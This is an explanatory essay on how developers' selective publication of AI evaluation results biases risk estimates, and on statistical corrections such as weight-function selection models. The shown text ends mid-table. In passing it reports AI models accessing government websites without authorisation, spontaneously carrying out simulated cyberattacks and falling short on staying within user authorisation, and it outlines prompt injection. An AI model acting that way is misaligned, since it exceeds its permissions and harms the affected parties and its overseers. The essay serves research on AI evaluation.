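# Correcting AI risk estimates for developers' selective publication of evaluation results

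## How does choosing what to publish bias an estimate?

Selective disclosure means choosing which results to publish based on what they were. Developers of large AI models test their own models, choose which tests to report, and publish the report when they release the model. If an unfavourable result is less likely to be reported than a favourable one, the average of the published results will make the model look safer than it is. Medicine, psychology and economics have dealt with the same problem in journal articles, called publication bias, for decades, and statisticians in those fields have developed ways to estimate what the average would have been if every result had been published.

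### Evaluations, system cards and risk estimates

An evaluation is a test of an AI model that yields a measured result. In a typical one, reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave the model 61 requests that break the company's usage policy, such as requests for help with malware. It made each request ten times while the model worked as a coding agent, with tools for writing and running programs, and the model refused 89% of the time. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the document in which a developer publishes such results for a released model. The Opus 5 card runs to more than 190 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in it in-house.

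A risk estimate uses a model's behaviour in evaluations to assess how much harm to expect from it. Some estimates are verbal, such as the overall judgement Anthropic gives after checking its models against framework thresholds. These are levels of capability or risk at which a developer's own safety policy requires further safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) to be "very low" for Opus 5. By September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised that judgement to "low" because recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

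Other risk estimates are numerical. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and asked them for probabilities. In their example, an expert learns that an AI model can solve the task "Unbreakable" and raises the chance of success at one step of an attack, writing the malware, by 5%. They stress that capabilities are only indicators of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and tries out language models prompted to play the experts as a substitute. Both kinds of estimator rely on evaluation results. An expert who sees only the results that make a model look weak or harmless will set the probabilities too low, however good the expert's judgement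 is.

### The error in a single result

Even an honest evaluation result usually differs a little from the true value. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. The standard error is the typical size of that noise. If attacks on a model succeed at a true rate p and an evaluation makes n independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 30% and n is 84, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so about two in three such evaluations would measure a rate between 25% and 35%.

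Anthropic ran each of its 61 requests ten times. If all 610 runs were independent, the standard error of the 89% refusal rate would be 1.3 points. But runs of the same request tend to give the same result. If they always did, there would be only 61 independent observations and the standard error would be 4.0 points. The right figure lies somewhere between the two. *evalci* cites a 2024 methods note by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated sampling were more than three times as large as those usually reported. In Anthropic's table for this evaluation, four Claude models have refusal rates between 89.00% and 92.37%, a range narrower than the larger standard error. Anthropic notes under the table that its highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error.

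### Combining results that truly differ

Meta-analysis, a term the statistician Gene Glass coined in 1976, statistically combines results from several studies into one estimate. In its simplest form, the analyst assumes that every study measures the same true value, so results differ only by sampling error. The analyst weights each result by one over the square of its standard error, so an evaluation with half the standard error of another counts four times as much.

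Evaluations of AI models seldom fit that assumption. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides a malicious instruction in material the model reads while doing a task. The technology news site VentureBeat compared Anthropic's figures for this attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. That gap is too large to attribute to sampling error, so the two evaluations measure different true rates.

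The random-effects model, the standard statistical model for this situation, splits each result into three parts:

result = θ + true deviation + sampling error

θ is the overall mean, the average true rate across all the evaluations one might run. The true deviation is how far this evaluation's true rate is from θ. Across evaluations, these deviations have a typical size τ, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Both the deviations and the sampling errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. Because the two are independent, the squares of their typical sizes add, so the total spread of results is √(τ² + standard error²).

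The weights change too. If τ is 15 points, an evaluation with a standard error of 2.5 points counts about 1.08 times as much as one with a standard error of 5, instead of four times as much, because the variation between evaluations is much larger than either standard error.

Before averaging any results, the analyst has to put them on one scale and decide what θ is an average over. For example, VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gives its prompt-injection result for GPT-5.5 as a robustness score of 0.963, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.7%. On what to average over, NIST, the US standards institute, published a statistical framework in February 2026 that distinguishes two options. As the trade site ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the broader population of similar questions.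 A risk estimate needs something like generalized accuracy, because attackers do not confine themselves to the attacks the developer tested.

### The selection function

All of this assumes that every relevant result is available. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) describes selection models as an extension of random-effects meta-analysis that drops this assumption. A selection model combines f(y), the distribution that results y would follow if all of them were published, with a selection function w(y), the probability that a result of size y gets published. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) introduces w with the example of an editor, Alice, who publishes a study with a probability that depends on its p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect). A developer with a finished evaluation also decides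 whether to publish it, but unlike Alice, the developer ran the study.

The published results then follow neither f nor w alone. Rufibach (2011), in *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis*, gives their distribution as

g(y) = w(y) f(y) / ∫ w(y) f(y) dy

The numerator gives less weight to results that are rarely published. The denominator is the average of w over all results, which is the share of results that gets published. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If w is the same for every y, it cancels and g equals f, so a developer who withheld results at random would leave readers with less data but no bias.

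Because of the same cancelling, a developer who publishes every favourable result and a quarter of the unfavourable ones produces the same g as one who publishes 40% of the favourable and 10% of the unfavourable. Rufibach notes that one can recover only relative weights from published results alone. The quantity to work with is therefore the relative publication probability, ω, which is the chance that an unfavourable result is published divided by the chance that a favourable one is. In both cases above, ω is 0.25.

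### An invented example

Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer runs 80 safety evaluations on a model, and the true mean attack success rate for such evaluations is 30%. The developer includes every result below 30% in the system card, but includes each result above 30% with probability one in four, so ω = 0.25. On average, 40 results fall on each side of 30%, and readers see 40 low results and 10 high ones.

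If all the evaluations measure the same true rate and differ only by a sampling error of 5 points, the low results average 26.0% and the high ones 34.0%. The mean of the 50 published results is then (40 × 26.0 + 10 × 34.0)/50, or 27.6%. The developer has lowered the mean by 2.4 points by hiding three quarters of the high results.

Now let the true rates differ as well, with τ = 15 points. The total spread becomes √(15² + 5²) = 15.8. The low results average 17.4%, the high ones 42.6%, and the published mean is 22.4%. The rule for publishing has not changed, and neither has the true mean, but the bias has grown to 7.6 points, a quarter of the true rate. (A normal curve this wide puts about 3% of results below zero, which no success rate can be. The example ignores that.)

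When the line sits at the true mean, the bias is about 0.80 × (1 − ω)/(1 + ω) × total spread, which gives these published means:

| Relative publication probability (ω) | Sampling error only (spread 5) | True rates differ too (spread 15.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| 0.25 | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| 0 (nothing unfavourable published) | 26.0% | 17.4% |

*Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (2019) treats the case in the bottom row as unrealistic for journals. Even in that case, selection on sampling noise biases the estimate by only 4 points, less than selection at ω = 0.5 does when the evaluations truly differ.

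Selecting among evaluations whose true rates differ biases an estimate far more than selecting on sampling noise, and the usual remedies correct less of that bias. Running four times as many attempts in each evaluation halves the sampling error, which raises the published mean from 27.6% to 28.8% when only noise separates the evaluations, but only from 22.4% to 22.7% when their true rates differ. Suppose an outside group instead reruns all 50 published evaluations with fresh attempts. If only noise separated them, the rerun gives 30% on average and exposes the problem. If the true rates differ, it gives about 23%, close enough to the system card that the group would probably report a successful replication. In that case, the published results were roughly right about the settings they covered but left out the settings in which the model does badly.

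The published results also don't look suspicious on their own. An analyst who fits the ordinary random-effects model to them would get a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 26%, which excludes the true 30%, and would estimate τ at about 13 points instead of 15.

The bias from selection also depends on where the cutoff for withholding results falls. Schimmack observes that losing half of the nonsignificant results barely matters in a literature where most results are significant, but can greatly inflate the estimate where most are not. Similarly, if the developer held back three quarters of the results above 50% and published everything below, only about one result in ten would be at risk of being withheld, and the published mean in the second case would be 27.7%.

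The invented τ of 15 points is a guess at the order of magnitude, but we should expect a large τ in a system card. Schimmack distinguishes direct replications, which repeat one study, from collections in which samples, procedures and measures all change, and argues that heterogeneity is a central feature of the evidence in such collections. A system card is such a collection. For Opus 5 alone, the model failed to refuse 11% of the malicious coding requests and 6.25% of the malicious computer-use tasks, while a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on a third evaluation.

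### From the file drawer to formal corrections

Psychologists and statisticians had suspected since at least the 1950s that published studies were a biased sample of the studies people carried out. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, named the problem and described its extreme case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that reach significance by chance and the other 95% stay in file drawers. He proposed calculating how many unpublished null results it would take to make a finding nonsignificant.

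In 1984, Hedges moved from counting missing studies to modelling them, and by 1992 had a version in which the chance of publication changes in steps at fixed p-values. From 1999, Copas let that chance depend separately on a result's size and its standard error. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) notes that most weighted methods need many studies to give a robust estimate, which limits their use when only a few exist. Sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the estimate under a range of assumptions that the data cannot settle, can still be used in that case.

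## Which evaluation results do AI developers leave out?

In medicine, publication bias mostly concerns whole studies that go unpublished. An AI developer has more ways to leave out a result, because it chooses which evaluations to run, on which version of a model and with which settings, and then writes the report itself. An omission counts as selective disclosure only if the result influenced the decision to leave it out. Outsiders can usually document an omission but not the reason for it, so most of the cases below show where selection could happen, without proving that it did.

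### Ways to leave a result out

A developer can disclose that it ran an evaluation without publishing the score or method. Meta said it had tested whether its model Llama 3.1 helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that Meta's whole public account of these tests was one sentence, which said that Meta had not detected a "meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do. Meta gave no score or method, and did not say whether the model's safeguards were on. Without a score, an analyst cannot combine this evaluation numerically with others.

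A developer can also report an evaluation for one model and drop it for the next. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scores developers' reports from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). On bias and stereotypes, Meta scored 3 for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3, 0 for Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and 1 for Llama 4. On environmental costs, it scored 3 for all of these models except Llama 3, so it had not cut its reporting across the board. Google's score on bias fell from 3 for Gemini 1.5 to 0 for Gemini 2.0. When a developer drops an evaluation, readers can't tell whether the newer model does worse on it.

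Results also depend on whether the evaluators switched on the model's safeguards, which include training that makes it refuse harmful requests and filters that block its answers. Bowen and colleagues found that Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while Anthropic reported them for Claude 3 and 3.5 only on a "low-refusal" version. OpenAI reported both for its model o1. Suppose an attacker gets past a model's safeguards 10% of the time, and the model then gives correct help 60% of the time. The attacker gets harmful help in 6% of attempts. A much weaker model that helps correctly 12% of the time, with safeguards that fail half the time, also gives 6%. If a developer publishes only the 6%, readers can't tell which kind of model it is, and this matters if someone steals the model or strips its safeguards. Customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 (train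 it further) on data of their choice, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove. If the developer publishes only the 60%, readers can't tell whether the safeguards work.

The choice of settings can have a similar effect. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI ran it on its model o3 in a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared this with SecureBio's own tests in a harder format, where the model must pick out every correct answer and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that virology skill had stopped improving. However, SecureBio published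 its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI did not ignore an existing recommendation.

Developers can also choose among versions of a model, as Meta did when it privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. Even after release, the version that customers use may differ from the one in the system card. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell online access to their models. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek has replaced the model it offers as "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

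Finally, a developer can release a product with no system card. A team led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge reviewed 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using information available at the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists only four with their own card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that acts on its user's behalf, is among the other 26. Many developers of these agents publish safety information about the underlying language model. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning, so the evaluations in the model's card do not cover it.

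### How much is missing

Leading Chinese companies publish safety results for few of their models. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, in The Indian Express, describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, and the result appeared at or before launch for only nine. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. It did not count general claims that a company had tested a model, and it gave no comparable figure for American companies.

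Reports from the more open companies also leave out a lot. Reed and colleagues checked the chemical and biological evaluations in three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. Two analysts scored most of the evaluations independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the scores became final. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but the best-documented single evaluations met only 11 of 20 criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. None of the three companies fully described how it had prompted and equipped the model to do its best, or gave a specific result that would have changed its conclusion.

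Leaving out human experts' scores can affect a reader's estimate of risk. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and found modest gains. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. On the virology test, the experts had answered a harder format than the model, which favors the model. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has improved since, so their counts do not represent the industry then or now.

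*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they explain the circumstances of the testing, with 2 for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of the tests (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). The low score for access matters most here, because access includes whether the safeguards were on. In the published scores, the seven reports by outside bodies average 0.98, only slightly better than the 0.80 for the thirteen by developers. The scores measure only how thorough the reporting was, so a company could get full marks after testing badly or leaving out its worst result.

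Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found a much larger gap between developers and outsiders. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 183 later sources, of which 152 came entirely from third parties. They scored them from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and content moderation. Developers' release reports averaged 0.72, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62.

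Part of that gap comes from the study's design. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so they would have missed papers that evaluated nothing. A developer's report, however, stayed in the sample and scored 0 on every subject it skipped. The average of 0.72 therefore reflects both how often developers report and how well they do it. The comparison still shows that outsiders can evaluate some subjects on which developers publish little, especially bias. Third parties also had almost nothing on moderation labour, because only the developer has the information.

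The largest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers scores instead of reports. It merges public leaderboards, evaluation logs and community contributions into one database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and about 102,000 results. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so outsiders cannot check most published results against a second measurement.

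In the 181 groups of results where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94, or 51.9%. Counted over all pairs with several reporting parties, the share is 7.2%. Neither figure measures the rate of misreporting, because the threshold takes no account of sampling error. If two organisations each test a model with a true score of 60% on 100 separately drawn questions, each result has a standard error of 4.9 points. The two results would then differ by more than 5 points almost half the time, even if both organisations were honest. With 1,000 questions each, that would happen about 2% of the time. Organisations that use the same questions should agree more closely than this, so sampling error probably explains some but not all of the 94 disagreements.

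### What a missing or conflicting result can mean

Different settings can also explain disagreements. The two scores for o3 on the virology test, 59% and 44%, differ mainly because of the answer format. A reader of *Evaluation Cards* would want to rule out such differences before suspecting a developer of picking the better number, but rarely can. Reuel and colleagues checked whether reports gave basic settings, such as the limit on answer length, for 180 pairs with both first-party and third-party results. On average, third parties reported 16.6% of these settings and developers reported none.

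A missing result is even harder to interpret, because the developer may never have run the evaluation. In Reuel and colleagues' survey of social impacts, people at AI developers said that good evaluations do not exist for some subjects, and that some organisations lack the staff to run them. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, the Future of Life Institute notes that there is no data on whether xAI's models can do AI research. The public cannot tell whether xAI ran such a test. If a developer skips an evaluation for lack of staff, that risk goes unmeasured, but the average of the evaluations it did run is still an unbiased estimate for the subjects they cover. If it skips the evaluation because it expects a bad score, the effect is the same as hiding a bad score.

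Security is another reason to withhold results. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, so the STREAM scoring still gave developers credit for details they withheld as sensitive if a third party vouched for them. But developers with security concerns have most reason to withhold the most alarming results. The selection function w (the chance of publication) would then fall as results get worse, as it would for a company protecting its reputation. When correcting an estimate, the motive matters less than whether the chance of publication depended on the result.

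None of these surveys can measure that dependence, because they cover only what developers published and how well they described it. Estimating the relative publication probability ω also requires some information about the results that stayed private. An average reporting score of 0.72 is compatible with an ω of 1, if developers are merely terse, and with an ω near zero.

### Which way selection runs

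The direction of selection is clearest for capability scores, because developers gain from publishing high ones. Staufer says that agent developers are "much more forthcoming" about capabilities than about safety. In the survey of social impacts, one person at a for-profit developer said that companies often run only evaluations that support product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. In *Evaluation Cards*, developers are the only source for 15.1% of model-benchmark pairs on agentic tasks and 12.5% on general ones, against 0.8% on safety, so outsiders check developers' capability claims least. If a risk estimate treats general capability as a sign of danger, selective publication of these scores makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

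For safety scores, such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, developers probably favour publishing results that look safe. The most direct evidence comes from interviews. One interviewee said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that their company plays down bias because of the political climate. The first describes companies withholding bad results, while the second describes a company avoiding a subject whatever the result, which biases an overall average only if the model does worse on that subject than on the others. The interviewers did not claim that their small sample was representative, and developers do publish some unflattering results. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 failed to refuse 11% of malicious coding requests. I think ω is probably below 1 for safety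 scores, but I have little idea how far below.

Developers have reasons to want either high or low scores on dangerous-capability tests, such as the virology test. A high score can push a model over a framework threshold and oblige the developer to add safeguards, which require time and money, so a developer in that position would prefer a low score. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, which had the effect of lowering its scores, whatever the reason for the choice. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with few refusals, which had the opposite effect because it showed what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards.

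If developers are more likely to publish alarming results than reassuring ones, ω is greater than 1 and the bias changes sign. In the invented example of the previous section, where the true rates differed, hiding three quarters of the high results lowered the published mean from 30% to 22.4%. Hiding three quarters of the low results instead would raise it to 37.6%. An analyst who assumed that developers always favour safe-looking results would correct this figure upwards, further from the true mean of 30%.

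### Why a developer might publish an alarming result

An alarming result can advertise a model's abilities. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* recounts that earlier in 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release its model Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding hidden software bugs. Months later Anthropic released a version of it. The announcement was a warning, but it also advertised an exceptionally capable model to customers.

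Developers may also disclose bad results because they need to explain a decision. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain added that it was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Bad results do a company less harm when the model is not on sale, and disclosing them shows that the company acts on its tests. But the quoted statement contains no scores, so an analyst could not use it in a meta-analysis.

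Developers also have less to gain from withholding results when someone else is about to publish their own. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of its newest model, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This pressure to publish is weaker than it could be, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms of service that restrict outside benchmarking or may discourage it.

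The law can also encourage disclosure. KBC cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, plans to warn investors that AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over those they leave out. Such a general warning makes it harder for Anthropic to present its models as harmless elsewhere, though it doesn't commit the company to any particular evaluation result.

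Developers may publish bad news late. OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, and the public learned of it in September. OpenAI said that it had meant to give the affected agencies a full account once its investigation was complete, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Of the 31 safety results that SemiAnalysis found for Chinese models, 22 appeared only after launch. Risk estimates made in the meantime could not take these disclosures into account, so ω may be lower for an estimate made on release day than for one made a year later.

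## How do Hedges's weight-function models correct for selection?

A weight-function model assigns each result a weight, which is the relative chance that a result like it gets published, and estimates the weights together with the mean. Hedges's 1984 paper treated the extreme case, in which nonsignificant differences are never published. Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, fitted weighted distributions to published results and suggested repeating the fit with families of weight functions to see how much the answer depends on which one is used.

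*Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) uses a step function with jumps at fixed p-value cut-offs, because researchers, reviewers and editors tend to see more significant results as more conclusive. *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size in the Presence of Publication Bias* (Vevea and Hedges, 1995) lets the mean effect vary with study characteristics. For AI evaluations, that would allow prompt injection and malicious coding to have different average success rates, so that a real difference between them is not mistaken for selection.

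### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed results, given values for the unknown quantities. Analysts choose the values that make it largest. The simplest weight-function model has one cut-off and three unknowns: the overall mean θ, the heterogeneity τ and the relative publication probability ω. In a medical meta-analysis, a favourable result is usually one significantly above zero, which means more than 1.96 standard errors above it (a one-sided p-value below 0.025). A published result yᵢ with standard error σᵢ then contributes

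Lᵢ = wᵢ × (1/sᵢ) φ((yᵢ − θ)/sᵢ) / Aᵢ

- sᵢ = √(τ² + σᵢ²) is the total spread, and φ is the standard normal density. The middle part of the formula is the ordinary random-effects model.
- wᵢ is 1 if the result is favourable and ω if it is not.
- Aᵢ = 1 − Bᵢ + ωBᵢ, where Bᵢ = Φ((1.96σᵢ − θ)/sᵢ) is the chance that a study with this standard error gives an unfavourable result, whether or not anyone publishes it. Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

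The correction comes from dividing by Aᵢ, the average chance of publication for a study of that precision. Aᵢ rises with θ because a larger true effect produces fewer unfavourable results, so dividing by it moves the best-fitting θ below the average of the published results. Without Aᵢ, the best-fitting θ would be the ordinary random-effects average, because the weight wᵢ does not contain θ.

Multiplying the contributions of all the results and taking logarithms gives, apart from a constant,

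log L = U log ω − Σ [log sᵢ + (yᵢ − θ)²/(2sᵢ²) + log Aᵢ]

where U is the number of unfavourable results that reached print. A computer searches for the θ, τ and ω that maximise this sum. Setting its derivative with respect to ω to zero gives Σ ωBᵢ/Aᵢ = U. Each term on the left is the probability that a published result of that precision is unfavourable, so the best ω is the one at which the model predicts as many published unfavourable results as there are. If all the standard errors are equal, the best θ and τ also reproduce the mean and variance of the published results. The model thus fits three unknowns to three features of the data: the average, the spread and the share of unfavourable results.

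*Step-function selection models for meta-analysis* (2024) sets the weight of the most favourable range to 1 because published results provide no information about absolute publication rates. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) gets those rates by using trial registries, which list both published and unpublished trials.

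### Where the estimate of ω comes from

The model infers selection from a shortage of unfavourable results. In an example by Viechtbauer (2020), three of ten studies have one-sided p-values below 0.025 and six have p-values between 0.025 and 0.975. The fitted model puts the relative publication probability of results in the middle range at 0.028. The estimate can be this low even though most of the published results are in that range, because the model compares them with the number expected without selection. If every true effect were zero, 95% of results would fall in the middle range and 2.5% below 0.025, a ratio of 38 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 among the published results.

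The estimated size of the shortage depends on the expected number of results, which the model calculates by assuming that true effects follow a normal distribution. If most evaluations of an AI model instead have low attack success rates and a few have very high ones, fewer results would lie just above the average than a normal curve predicts, and the fitted ω could come out below 1 even for a developer that published everything. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, warns that most selection models can perform poorly when true effects are not normal or not independent.

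Part of the evidence does not depend on the normal assumption. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, point out that normal sampling error smooths the distribution of results, whatever the true effects look like, so without selection the distribution cannot jump at a cut-off. If it does jump, the ratio of its heights on the two sides equals the ratio of the publication probabilities. Estimating ω from the jump alone takes a lot of data. In the invented example from the first section, where a developer ran 80 evaluations and hid three quarters of the results above 30%, readers would see about four results in the two percentage points below 30% and one in the two above. Nearly all the other information about ω comes from results further from the cut-off, where the assumed shape matters.

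### Replication pairs and variation in precision

Andrews and Kasy give two ways to estimate publication probabilities without assuming a shape for the true effects.

One uses replications. If someone repeats a study with the same method and precision, and nobody has selected on the results, then an original of 25% with a replication of 35% is exactly as likely as the reverse. Selection acts only on the original, so it breaks this symmetry, and for any two values a and b

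(density of original b, replication a) / (density of original a, replication b) = p(b)/p(a)

where p is the chance of publication. Andrews and Kasy extend the method to replications whose precision differs from the original's.

In the invented example, rerunning the 50 published evaluations barely changed their average, but comparing each evaluation's two scores gives evidence of selection. If true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and sampling errors of 5, about 5.7 of the 80 evaluations should score below 30% at first and above it on the rerun, and another 5.7 should move from above to below. The developer publishes all of the first group and a quarter of the second, so the published set should include about 5.7 evaluations that moved up and 1.4 that moved down, a ratio of 4 to 1 that recovers ω = 0.25. But this estimate rests on about seven evaluations, and even without selection,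 a split at least as uneven as six to one happens one time in eight.

The other way uses differences in precision among the original studies. If true effects do not depend on standard errors, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with extra noise, and selection on significance breaks that pattern. This assumption is doubtful for attack success rates, because their standard error depends on the rate itself. With 84 attempts, it is 5 points at a true rate of 30% and 2.4 points at 5%. Differences in precision also provide little information when heterogeneity is large. With τ = 15 points, halving the standard error from 5 to 2.5 points reduces the total spread only from 15.8 to 15.2 points.

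Andrews and Kasy tried both methods on 18 economics experiments that another team had replicated. Using the replications, they estimated that insignificant results were 0.029 times as likely to be published as significant ones (standard error 0.027). Using only the original estimates and their standard errors, they got 0.038 (standard error 0.051). The agreement is reassuring because the two methods rest on different assumptions. However, the replicators had picked the most important significant finding in each paper, so 0.029 is a result's relative chance of being published and then picked for replication.

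### Moving the step to a threshold

A p-value cut-off suits a journal because scientists want to know whether an effect differs from zero. An AI developer has little reason to care whether an attack success rate is significantly above zero, and more reason to care whether it exceeds a framework threshold or the previous model's rate.

Adapting the model to a framework threshold c takes two changes. Low rates are now the favourable ones, so a result below c gets a weight of 1 and a result above c gets ω. The average chance of publication becomes

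Aᵢ = Φ((c − θ)/sᵢ) + ω[1 − Φ((c − θ)/sᵢ)]

The rest of the likelihood stays the same. Unlike a p-value cut-off, which falls at a different score for each standard error, c is the same score for every evaluation on the same scale. Andrews and Kasy's proof for the precision method assumes that publication depends on the result divided by its standard error, so it does not directly cover a fixed c.

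If the developer compares each result with its predecessor's, the step in the weight function falls at a different score for each evaluation. Suppose 20% of attacks succeeded against the old model on one test and 45% on another. A score of 30% for the new model would be worse than the old score on the first test but better on the second. The analyst can subtract the predecessor's score from each result, which puts every step at zero, and use the standard error of the difference. θ is then the average change since the last model, and the analyst has to add back the old model's average to get a level of risk. Any selection in the old system card would carry over into that estimate.

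The step-function model also allows several steps. For example, results better than the predecessor's could have a weight of 1, results worse than the predecessor's but below the framework threshold a weight of ω₁, and results above the threshold a weight of ω₂. Estimating each extra weight requires published results in its range, and few cards would have many results above a framework threshold.

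### Solving the invented example backwards

Suppose that an analyst sees the 50 published results from the invented example, with their mean of 22.4%. The analyst knows that the total spread s is 15.8 points and that the step c is at 30%, but not that the true mean is 30%. *Step-function selection models for meta-analysis* gives a formula for the average published result. Mirrored so that low results are favourable, it becomes

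published mean = θ − s × (1 − ω) φ(a) / [Φ(a) + ω(1 − Φ(a))], where a = (c − θ)/s

The fraction multiplied by s is the bias in units of the total spread. θ also appears inside a, so the equation has no tidy solution, but trial and error works. With ω = 0.5, a true mean of 25% would give a published mean of 21.3%, and a true mean of 27% would give 23.1%. About 26.2% gives the observed 22.4%. Repeating this for other values of ω gives:

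| Assumed ω | Corrected mean | Published results above 30% that the model predicts, out of 50 | Evaluations run, if all results below 30% were published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 22.4% | 16 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 26.2% | 13 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 30.0% | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 34.6% | 7 | 112 |

All four rows fit the published mean and the known spread equally well, so those two numbers cannot determine ω. But ten of the 50 published results are above 30%, and in the third column only the row for ω = 0.25 matches that.

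Ten is a small number, though, and could easily have been eight or twelve by chance. If the mean and the split come out exactly as expected, the 95% interval is about 0.09 to 0.7 for ω and about 23% to 37% for the true mean. The ordinary random-effects model gave roughly 19% to 26% for the same results. The corrected interval is nearly twice as wide and contains the true mean.

The last column shows how much it would help to know the number of evaluations run. If the analyst knew that the developer had run 80 and published every result below 30%, only ω = 0.25 would fit. *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2024) builds such information into the likelihood. Each measured but unreported result contributes its probability of going unreported, which here is 1 − Aᵢ.

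### When the step or the spread is wrong

The corrected figures depend on the analyst placing the step at the developer's cutoff. Suppose the analyst places it at 39.8%, where a result is significantly above 30% (30 plus 1.96 standard errors of 5 points), but the developer actually withholds results above 30%. The table below shows the effect of this mistake, with the analyst's step rounded to 40%, and of an equal mistake in the other direction. The estimates are what a very large set of results would give if the model had the correct spread.

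| Assumed step | Corrected mean, with ω fixed at 0.25 | Estimated ω | Corrected mean, with ω estimated |
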